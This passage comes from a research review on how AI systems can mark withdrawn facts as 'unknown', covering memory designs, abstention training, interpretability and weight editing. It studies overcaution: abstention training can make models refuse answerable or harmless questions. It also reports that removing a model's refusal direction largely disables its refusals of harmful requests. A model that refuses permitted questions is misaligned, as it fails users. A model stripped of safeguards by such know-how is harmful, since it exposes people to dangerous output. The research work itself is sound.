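None of the three questions has "unknown" as its right answer. The direct question is like "Is A the captain?", to which the answer is "no" once A has stepped down. Chao and colleagues used a language model as judge and told it to fail any reply to the direct question that claimed ignorance. STALE therefore measures whether a system stops relying on the old fact. An edit to "unknown" requires this too, but a system could pass all three questions and still invent a name when asked who the new captain is. The ordinary requests do test whether a system can help without knowing the replacement fact. For example, an assistant can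 suggest a taxi to a man with a broken leg without knowing how he has been getting to work.

The low scores also partly reflect the length of the history, since a model may miss one remark among 50 sessions. Chao and colleagues accept this because a real assistant has to find the evidence as well as reason about it. The judge seems reliable enough, since it agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 sampled replies and was usually too strict when it was wrong.

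Retrieving the newer evidence did not ensure that LightMem answered correctly. It retrieved that evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, but when it did so for false-premise questions, its reply still failed 99% of the time. In one case, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the system said so when asked directly. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and began giving advice about Seattle.

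Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new remark. It compared the new remark with three memories, which included the old remark in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old remarks as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the wording of the later question largely determined which one the model used.

### When the old statement stays in view

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the harm an old statement does when the new one appears alongside it. They used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. An early statement might name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one might name Thomas Kyd. The right answer is then Kyd, whatever the model learned in training.

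Poikarayil and colleagues took 74 questions with one old and one new statement and prepared two prompts for each, both with four statements. One prompt had the new statement and three unrelated ones, and the other had the old statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. They told the models that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly without the old statement, but only 44.6% with it. Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, fell from 100% to 87.8%. Across the two models, 50 answers went from right to wrong, and in every case the model gave the old value.

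This comparison is clean because the length of the prompt barely changed and the right answer was always in it. However, the old statements usually matched common knowledge and the new ones were fictional, so the models may have favoured the old statements because they agreed with their training, rather than because they were old. Poikarayil and colleagues point this out, and suggest swapping the order or using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations. But a real withdrawn fact would usually have the same advantage, since the model has often learned the old answer.

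Each of these questions has a newer value, so "unknown" is never right. But an earlier version of the experiment used a prompt that encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN", and its results show what made the model abstain. These are the counts for the same 74 questions:

| Statements in the prompt | New value | Old value | "UNKNOWN" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New one only | 28 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
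| New one and three unrelated | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Old and new | 11 | 16 | 45 | 2 |
| Old, new and two unrelated | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

On the 74 questions with a conflicting older statement, the model abstained 46 times when the prompt contained only the statement that answered the question. Adding the older statement barely changed the number of abstentions. On the benchmark's other 26 questions, which had no conflicting older statement, the model answered 25 correctly from the one relevant statement and almost never abstained. Those facts mostly agreed with common knowledge, since Qwen2.5 could answer 19 of the 26 questions without any statements, compared with none of the 74.

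The most likely explanation is that the model answered "UNKNOWN" when it treated a statement as false. If so, the evidence from ELKEN is weaker, because its events are also invented and its prompt also offers "unknown" as a reply. A model could get some of those answers right by treating the news as false, without inferring what follows from it. A test with real events would avoid this problem, as would a control in which an equally surprising event does not change the answer.

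Poikarayil and colleagues dropped the prompt that mentioned abstention because so many "UNKNOWN" replies made it hard to see how often the model chose the old value. Their final prompt asked for the shortest possible answer and did not mention abstention, and neither model abstained on any of the 74 questions. If the earlier run also used Qwen2.5-7B, a sentence in the instructions changed whether that model abstained often or not at all. The success of prompting a model to answer "unknown" is therefore likely to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

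Larger models may fail at a different step. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) studied conflicts between retrieved text and what a model learned in training. It found that smaller models rarely detect the conflict, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their own judgments about whether the fact is the kind that changes. This fits the STALE results, where several models could say that a belief was out of date but then relied on it anyway.

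### Recording that a fact has ended

If a model handles two competing statements badly, a system can try to settle the conflict before the statements reach the model. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents ERASE, a system that does this each time a new document arrives. ERASE stores facts as short sentences, each with a dated record of when it was true or false.

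ERASE first retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document. A language model then classifies whether the document supports each fact, makes it false or doesn't affect it. If the store contains "Mary works in a warehouse" and the document reports that she lost her warehouse job, ERASE adds "false" and the date to the record. The model then tries to rewrite the false sentence as a true one, using the document and other facts that still hold. "Mary and Bob work at UPS" might become "Bob works at UPS" after Mary leaves. If it finds no true version, it can reply "no rewrite possible", and the old fact stays marked as false without a replacement. Finally, ERASE adds any new facts from the document.

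This is very close to what is needed when a fact stops being true. After Messi's transfer, the entry "Messi captains Inter Miami" would be true until the date of the announcement and false afterwards, so the system could still answer questions about the past. But the rewriting step is risky, because a model turning the entry into a true sentence about the captaincy may guess a plausible name. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language models can introduce false information when they edit the store.

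The system must also show the false entry to the model that answers the question. Li and colleagues describe ERASE as retrieving true facts, but their prompt includes each retrieved fact's full record of truth values. If the prompt lists "Messi captains Inter Miami" as true in May and false in July, that record supports answering "unknown" in July. If the system leaves the entry out, nothing in the prompt shows that the captaincy has changed, and the model may answer "Messi" from its training. Deleting the old fact from a memory has the same drawback.

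Li and colleagues compared ERASE with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which adds new documents to a store without changing the old ones and retrieves relevant passages for each question. On questions about news, after the systems had read all the articles, ERASE was about 13 percentage points more accurate with Mixtral 8x7B and about 6 points more accurate with Llama 3 8B. On simulated conversations in which a fact had changed at least twice, ERASE raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.9% with Mixtral and from 55.2% to 65.2% with Llama. When a change followed only indirectly from what the speakers said, ERASE did no better overall than a simpler system that stored separate facts without editing them. It often failed to retrieve all the facts that needed to change, and the models often failed to work out the consequences.

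The news results do not show how well ERASE deals with withdrawn facts, because "unknown" was never an answer option. Li and colleagues chose facts that had at least two different values over the period, and asked the model to choose among all the values that were true at some time. The "no rewrite possible" instruction is sensible, but these scores do not show how it affects answers.

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built alongside STALE, records a missing answer more explicitly. It sorts memories into slots such as "current commute mode" and "current base location". When a new remark arrives, a language model looks for old memories in any slot that the remark might affect, and decides whether to keep each one, archive it, replace it or mark the matter as unresolved. If the old value is no longer safe to use and no reliable new one exists, CUPMem marks the slot as "unknown-current". The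 old memory stays in the archive, but the system does not base new answers on it. After the broken leg, for example, the commute slot could be unknown until the user says how he is travelling.

CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini as its language model, scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. It passed 78% of the false-premise questions about the same attribute and 75% of those about propagated conflicts, far more than any other system. On ordinary requests, it scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Blocking an outdated premise evidently does not ensure that the assistant gives good advice.

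CUPMem is a promising design for edits to "unknown", but its score measures the whole system, not how often CUPMem used the unknown marker or whether it did so in the right cases. Chao and colleagues also describe CUPMem as a prototype for this particular problem. Its slots cover aspects of a user's life, so it would need new ones to store facts about football clubs or trade bodies.

### Facts that depended on the ended one

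An ended fact can also undermine other entries in the memory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle this by storing memories in a graph that records which ones support others and which ones the agent used in a decision. When new evidence contradicts or updates a memory, PACMI follows these links and gives each affected memory one of four states:

- *Active* memories can support answers about the present.
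- *Needs-verification* memories depended on something that has changed, so the system can still use them but gives them less weight.
- *Historical-only* memories are mainly for questions about the past.
- *Superseded* memories state an old value that newer evidence has replaced.

Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes from this that the user can stay there, and decides to book it. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the note about rooms as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical-only. Memories that resemble the note but do not depend on it stay active. PACMI keeps all the text, so the agent can still explain why it chose the hotel.

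Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with one question about the present, one about the past, and one with an outdated premise. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, a system modelled on an existing memory design called A-MEM. The whole difference came from the questions with outdated premises, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. PACMI makes an extra call to a language model to check each question for such a premise. Without that check, its score on those questions fell to 50%.

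Following the links between memories contributed much less to the answers. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually saw most of them along with the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The links might matter more in a large memory, but the experiment does not test this.

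A system that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. After it changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist, it could no longer retrieve the earlier profession. ROME and the other weight-editing methods that Yin and colleagues tested had a similar problem with former office-holders. A memory system can avoid this problem with little extra work by keeping the old entry and changing only its status.

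PACMI's results do not yet show that it can handle withdrawn facts. Every test case supplied a new value, and Wang and colleagues gave the system the correct links between memories, which a real agent would have to work out from text. None of the four states quite means "this has ended and the successor is unknown". "Superseded" implies a replacement. "Needs-verification" is the closest label for a retracted claim, but PACMI applies it to conclusions that depended on a changed memory. The software has a further state, "stale", for a memory that new evidence directly contradicts, which sounds suitable for an ended fact, but no case in the benchmark used it.

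### The cost of marking the wrong fact

A system that marks facts as outdated will sometimes mark one that is still true. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes using 530 questions about invented users, 120 of them about facts that had expired. When every memory was labeled correctly, dropping the outdated ones raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5%. Two Claude models gained slightly more.

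Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, on a subset of 204 questions. The benefit shrank and eventually reversed. At the highest error rate, with up to half of the labels wrong, filtering out memories made all three models about 18 percentage points less accurate than keeping every memory without labels. Removing a current fact that the question depended on did more damage than keeping an outdated one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% of the relevant labels corrupted, filtering still improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated facts, but by only 4.7 when they removed current ones.

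Wrong labels could still mislead the model when every memory was kept and only labelled. With enough of them, GPT-4o-mini scored about 12 points lower than with no labels, although the correct fact was always in the prompt. Marking Messi's captaincy as "ended" would mislead a model in the same way if the transfer turned out to be a rumour. If a report is unconfirmed, the entry should say that the captaincy may have ended and give the source, so that a later denial can restore the old answer.

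## Why does training a model to admit ignorance not solve the problem?

Developers already train models to say "I don't know", but this training mostly doesn't handle withdrawn facts, because it teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. After Messi's transfer, a model still has an answer to "Who captains Inter Miami?" that it learned from years of text and that is now out of date.

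### How the training works

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model a correct answer to every training question, including questions it could not have answered itself. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that this teaches a model to guess. Their alternative, an early and influential one, has four steps:

1. The pre-trained model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares each reply with the stored correct answer. Questions that the model got right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set.
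3. The researchers add a line to each example asking whether the model is sure of its answer. The reply is "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.
4. They fine-tune the model on all of these examples.

The trained model answers a question and then states whether it is sure, so a developer can hold back the unsure answers. In one variant, the model expresses uncertainty instead of giving an answer. Another variant needs no stored answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied replies get "I am unsure".

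Zhang and colleagues scored the models on average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of the training data, it scored 77.4 and 67.4 respectively. Smaller models gained less, and LLaMA-7B did slightly worse with R-Tuning on one set of unfamiliar factual questions (74.6 against 78.1).

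### Rewarding abstention

More recent methods often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a program rewards the good ones. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. A model that maximises this reward should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 75% if λ is 3. When the penalty was only stated in the prompt, the frontier models they tested on mathematics, medicine and science almost never abstained, however severe it was.

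Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and to explain what information is missing. On unanswerable questions, it performed about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. Such explanations would be useful after a withdrawal, since "Messi has left and I don't know who replaced him" is much more informative than "unknown".

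*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying facts that have ended. It uses TimeQA, a collection of questions about facts that hold only for certain periods, with a document to consult for each question. Some questions ask about a gap between those periods. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the right reply was "No Answer".

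Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked reasoning from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a correct "No Answer" and up to 2 for a correct answer. The small model matched the reference answer exactly on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better without special training (44.1% and 37.1%).

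The model's abstentions improved less evenly than its answers. On easier questions, reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than fine-tuning alone, but on harder ones the model started to answer many questions that had no answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that an untrained model abstained less as they added more extracted facts to the prompt, even when abstaining was right. A long briefing about Inter Miami might therefore make a model more likely to name a captain.

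TimeQA supplies dated documents, so a model can work out from the text that a question has no answer for a given period. A model answering from memory has no such text, and if a fact ended after training, nothing the model learned shows that it ended.

### Why a withdrawn fact counts as known

Suppose a developer applies R-Tuning while Messi is still captain. The model's answer, "Messi", matches the stored answer, so the question goes into the certain set and the model learns to express certainty when answering it. When Messi leaves, the model does not change, so it still answers "Messi" with the same certainty.

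The other methods have the same problem. If the model answers "Messi" all ten times, the variant without stored answers also puts the question in the certain set. Penalizing errors doesn't help either, because "Messi" was correct when the developer trained the model.

If the developer updated the stored answers and trained again, "Messi" would count as wrong, and the model could learn to reply "unknown" to that question. But the developer would have to know that the captaincy had ended, so this is an edit carried out by fine-tuning. Some unlearning methods likewise train models to say "I don't know" about facts they have learned well. Retraining would not help the model recognise the next captaincy to end, since that will also happen after training.

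A model's confidence carries some information about whether an answer is current, but too little for an edit to rely on. Elbadry and colleagues found that models are on average less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones, but more confident in them than in invented ones. A model that abstained when its confidence was low would therefore drop the invented names first. To stop most of the outdated names, it would also have to withhold many correct answers, since models are often just as confident in the outdated ones.

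### What makes a model decline to answer

Studies of models' internal workings give an independent check on this argument. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can break these into features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations and tends to respond to one kind of content.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to known names, and others to unknown names, across all four types. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated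 a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

They then changed the activations while the model was answering:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here x is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the push. Pushing along the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Pushing along the known-entity direction had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

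Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the reason. When a prompt contains a familiar name, later parts of the network attend to it and collect the stored facts about it. The unknown-entity feature suppresses this attention, so fewer facts reach the answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

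When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

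"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" includes an example that resembles a withdrawn fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It had recognised his name, and its "known answer" features were weakly active even though it had no correct answer ready. Suppressing those features strongly enough made it decline. When asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model answered that it could not name a paper with confidence.

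This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, and the transfer changes the relation between Messi and Inter Miami without making either name less familiar. New names are easier to detect. When Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features responded to them more often. The mechanism therefore supports the central argument, although neither team tested a fact that had stopped being true.

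A model may also detect that it should abstain and still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on questions that had no definite answer or whose answer was missing from the accompanying text. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between these scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the answer word still scored higher in 27% of the unanswerable cases, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

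Nguyen and colleagues traced the result to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. Components in earlier layers promote answering, and those in later layers counteract them, often too weakly. Tenfold amplification of the components that promote answering almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but even 1,000-fold amplification of those that promote abstention barely reduced unsupported answers.

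A small classifier that reads these components made decisions 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did by themselves, with 2.5 times fewer wrong abstentions. But the classifier can only use evidence that is already inside the model. When a fact has been withdrawn, the model may contain no evidence of the change until somebody gives it that information.

### Can a model learn which answers to distrust?

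A model could learn that captains change often and treat any captain's name it has memorized as possibly out of date, so it might not need to be told that Messi has left.

Some evidence suggests that models could do this. *MuLan* (2024) compared facts that change, such as who is president, with facts that don't. It found differences in the models' confidence, internal representations and responses to updates. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) tested how well 12 models recognise questions whose answers change. It also trained a small classifier to recognise them, whose output improved estimates of whether a model knew an answer.

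Abstention may already be linked to dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B declines for lack of knowledge, it nearly always begins with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". This could be a stock phrase, so it is weak evidence that the refusals depend on whether a topic is likely to have changed. Van Adrichem and colleagues' fine-tuned OLMo2 models often refused prompts about recurring facts, possibly because they had learned to abstain when an answer was likely to have changed.

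Caution about facts that may have changed is valuable before anyone announces a change. "Messi, according to my training data, but this may have changed" is a good answer to a question about a captain. But this caution can't replace an edit to "unknown", because it applies to a whole category of facts and doesn't distinguish the ones that have changed. Suppose two captains have just left in a league of 30 clubs. A model that answers "unknown" for every club is right about two and discards 28 good answers. If it gives all 30 names with a warning, it still names the two captains who have left.

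Abstention training is more promising when combined with information about the event. A memory or a prompt would identify the fact that has ended, and the training would make the model more likely to answer "unknown" when it has no replacement. ELKEN tested stating the event in the prompt, and TimeQA tested something like the abstention training. None of these experiments combined the two on withdrawn facts.

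### When abstention spreads

Abstention training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. The best measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, who tested their models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 1,531 questions that the accompanying passages do not answer. The table shows their results after training on the easier TimeQA questions.

| Model | Correct abstentions, out of 1,531 | Wrong abstentions |
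|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 1,062 | 330 |

A model can learn when to abstain on one kind of question but lose that ability on another. Fine-tuning made the larger model abstain correctly more than five times as often, but its wrong abstentions rose from 19 to 330. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost stopped abstaining on this test.

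How often a model abstains depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in its training data. In the original easier TimeQA set, 12.4% of the questions had no answer, and the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model answered "No Answer" to every question. Fine-tuning a model on a batch of withdrawn facts carries the same risk, because the answer to every example is "unknown".

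Careful selection of the training examples can reduce the damage. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) presents CRaFT, a method that first measures how often the model is right and how certain it is. It then trains the model briefly as a trial and measures both again, because fine-tuning can change what a model can answer. The developer uses both sets of measurements to choose which questions to train the model to abstain on. For withdrawn facts, the training examples would also need to include questions about captains who have not left, so that the model doesn't learn to answer "unknown" to every question about a captain.

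### Is "I don't know" the same as a refusal?

Policy refusals depend on a model's rules rather than its knowledge, but if they share internal mechanisms with admissions of ignorance, training one could change the other. Teaching a model to say "unknown" about withdrawn facts might make it refuse harmless requests, and reducing its needless abstentions might weaken its safeguards.

The best-known result on policy refusals comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found a direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

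Later work complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cone-shaped regions of directions with the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each category had its own direction. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

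Three studies from 2026 directly compare policy refusal with "I don't know", and their results differ on how much the two overlap. Son, Kim and colleagues, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a large overlap. They propose that a model first selects refusal, then selects the reason in its last layers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller overlap, and Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost none.

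| Study | Main models | Cosine between the two directions | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 | 0.70 to 0.79 at the closest layer | Adding either direction generally produced more refusals |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 at the most effective layers | Changing either direction affected both behaviours |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most | Removing the policy direction cut policy refusals from 98% to 16%, while "don't know" replies went from 82% to 88% |

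The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Son and colleagues used closely matched prompts, pairing a request for an invented person's phone number with a similar request about a real person. Both look like requests for private information, so policy may affect the response even when the person doesn't exist. Itai and colleagues took their knowledge questions from general trivia, replacing real names with invented ones, and took their harmful requests from a separate collection. A question about a football captain is more like the trivia, so their smaller overlap is probably the better estimate for it.

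A low cosine does not guarantee that an edit will leave policy refusals unchanged. *The Geometry of Refusal* found that even perpendicular directions can interfere with each other when researchers intervene on them. In one of Itai and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B said it didn't recall an invented film character. After the researchers subtracted the policy direction, it credited the role to an actress who was also invented.

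Removing a direction can also have a different effect from adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests, so those refusals partly depend on something else. But adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of every kind, including those of harmless requests, at nearly the same rate. Which direction was added mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context.

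An edit to "unknown" adds abstention, so the results on adding a direction are more relevant. They suggest that a general push towards "I don't know" would affect answers well beyond the withdrawn fact, and that an edit has to make abstention depend on the question. Tests of the edited model should include questions about other captains and ordinary requests unrelated to football.

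## How can "unknown" be written into a model's weights?

An ordinary editing method can write "unknown" into a model's weights by using "I don't know" as the new answer. In the test closest to this case, the best methods removed most of the old answers and left most other facts usable, but it is much less clear what the edited models output instead. Tests of ordinary edits suggest that a model can change its answer to one question and still answer another as if the old fact were true.

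### How ROME changes one fact

Most later work on editing weights builds on a method called ROME. Before designing it, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran each prompt in three ways. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the words that name the subject, which often made the model lose the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run. If this brought back the right answer, they inferred that the state helped the model recall the fact.

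Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers had a much larger effect there than attention, which moves information between words. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

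Each MLP layer contains two matrices of weights. The first helps to turn the incoming signal into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a store, in which each k is a key and each v is the value filed under it. To change the captain of Inter Miami, an editor would take three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The editor runs the model on "Inter Miami" after each of 50 short random texts, records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages the results to get k\*.
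2. **Find the value.** The editor searches for a vector v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token.
3. **Install the pair.** The editor changes W so that k\* now produces v\*.

The search in the second step minimises a sum of two terms:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z\left[x \mid p'\right] \,\|\, P\left[x \mid p'\right]\right)$$

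Here P is the original model's probability, P<sub>z</sub> is the probability with z in place of the layer's output, and x<sub>j</sub> is one of the random texts. The first term rewards the new answer o\* after a prompt p, such as "The captain of Inter Miami is". The second term penalises changes in how the model continues p′, "Inter Miami is a", so that the model still treats Inter Miami as a football club.

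The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

C summarises the keys the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ times the number (C<sup>−1</sup>k\*)<sup>⊤</sup>k, which is large only if k resembles k\* when weighted by C<sup>−1</sup>. The change is called rank-one because it can move outputs only along a single direction. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

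### Editing many facts

ROME forces one new pair into the matrix exactly, and the side effects build up when an editor repeats this for many facts. MEMIT instead solves for a whole batch together. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its objective as

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\tilde\Delta} \; \|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

K<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>1</sub> hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K<sub>0</sub> and V<sub>0</sub> hold those of the facts to preserve. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so editors usually estimate K<sub>0</sub> from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Reducing the error in one term can increase it in the other, and a large enough batch of edits will disturb the preserved facts.

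AlphaEdit removes this competition by projecting the change onto directions that the preserved keys do not use. It multiplies Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK<sub>0</sub> = 0, and therefore

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

The outputs for the sampled facts then stay the same. In practice almost every direction gets some use, so Fang and colleagues treat those with very little use as unused, which makes the protection approximate. Another term in their objective protects earlier edits.

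After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the new facts and MEMIT on 65.7%. AlphaEdit scored 67.9 for leaving other facts alone and MEMIT 51.6, down from 89.5 before any editing. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) reports more damage in its own test of continual editing. On one set of questions, AlphaEdit scored 91.4% on reliability (success on the edited facts) but only 37.9% on locality (leaving other facts alone), and MEMIT scored almost nothing on either.

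*WISE* (2024) copies one MLP layer into a "side memory" and writes the edits there, leaving the original layer unchanged. A routing mechanism uses the model's activations to classify whether a question concerns an edit, and sends it through the copy if it does and the original if it doesn't. To stop edits from overwriting one another, WISE writes them into several random subsets of the copied weights and then merges these. Questions that go through the original layer get their old answers, so locality depends largely on the routing. SERAC relies on a similar classification, which was often wrong in Peng and colleagues' tests.

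### What is different about "I don't know"

An edit to "unknown" has to apply to only one relation, but ROME's key identifies only the subject. A question about Inter Miami's stadium produces nearly the same key as one about its captain, so both retrieve the new value. This need not cause trouble in an ordinary edit, because if v\* represents "the captain is B", later layers can leave that unused when the question is about the stadium. But "I don't know" is a possible reply to any question, so a value that produced it for every question about Inter Miami would satisfy the first term of the search just as well. The second term does little to prevent this, since a model can still identify Inter Miami as a football club while declining to name its stadium. Adding prompts about the stadium, the league and the owners to that term seems a simple precaution.

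Chat models also already produce the phrase readily. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppressed a default tendency to decline. The easiest way to make such a model abstain may therefore be to make "Inter Miami" look unfamiliar, which would affect its answers to every question about the club. Nobody has checked whether editing methods work this way, but the tools Ferrando and colleagues used to detect known and unknown names could test it.

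Withdrawing many facts at once creates a further difficulty because they all share one target. W is linear, so if an unedited club's key is close to an average of the edited clubs' keys, its new output will be close to the same average of the edited values. In ordinary edits, those values make different names more likely and partly cancel out. When every value makes "I don't know" more likely, the effects add up, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on the unedited club too. MEMIT and AlphaEdit should limit this for clubs that resemble facts in their Wikipedia sample.

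### Replacing real facts with "I don't know"

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to editing a fact to "unknown". They treat unlearning as an edit to an empty answer, and they used five editing methods to replace facts with sentences that express ignorance. The facts, which the models had learned in pre-training, came from 217 questions about authors and general knowledge. In the main test, they replaced 40 facts this way and used the remaining questions to check for damage to the models' other knowledge.

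Each reply's score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in it. Llama2-7B scored 0.82 before editing, and the table shows its scores afterwards. The GRACE method keeps its edits in a separate list of keys and values.

| Method | Withdrawn facts | Withdrawn facts, rephrased question | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
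| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

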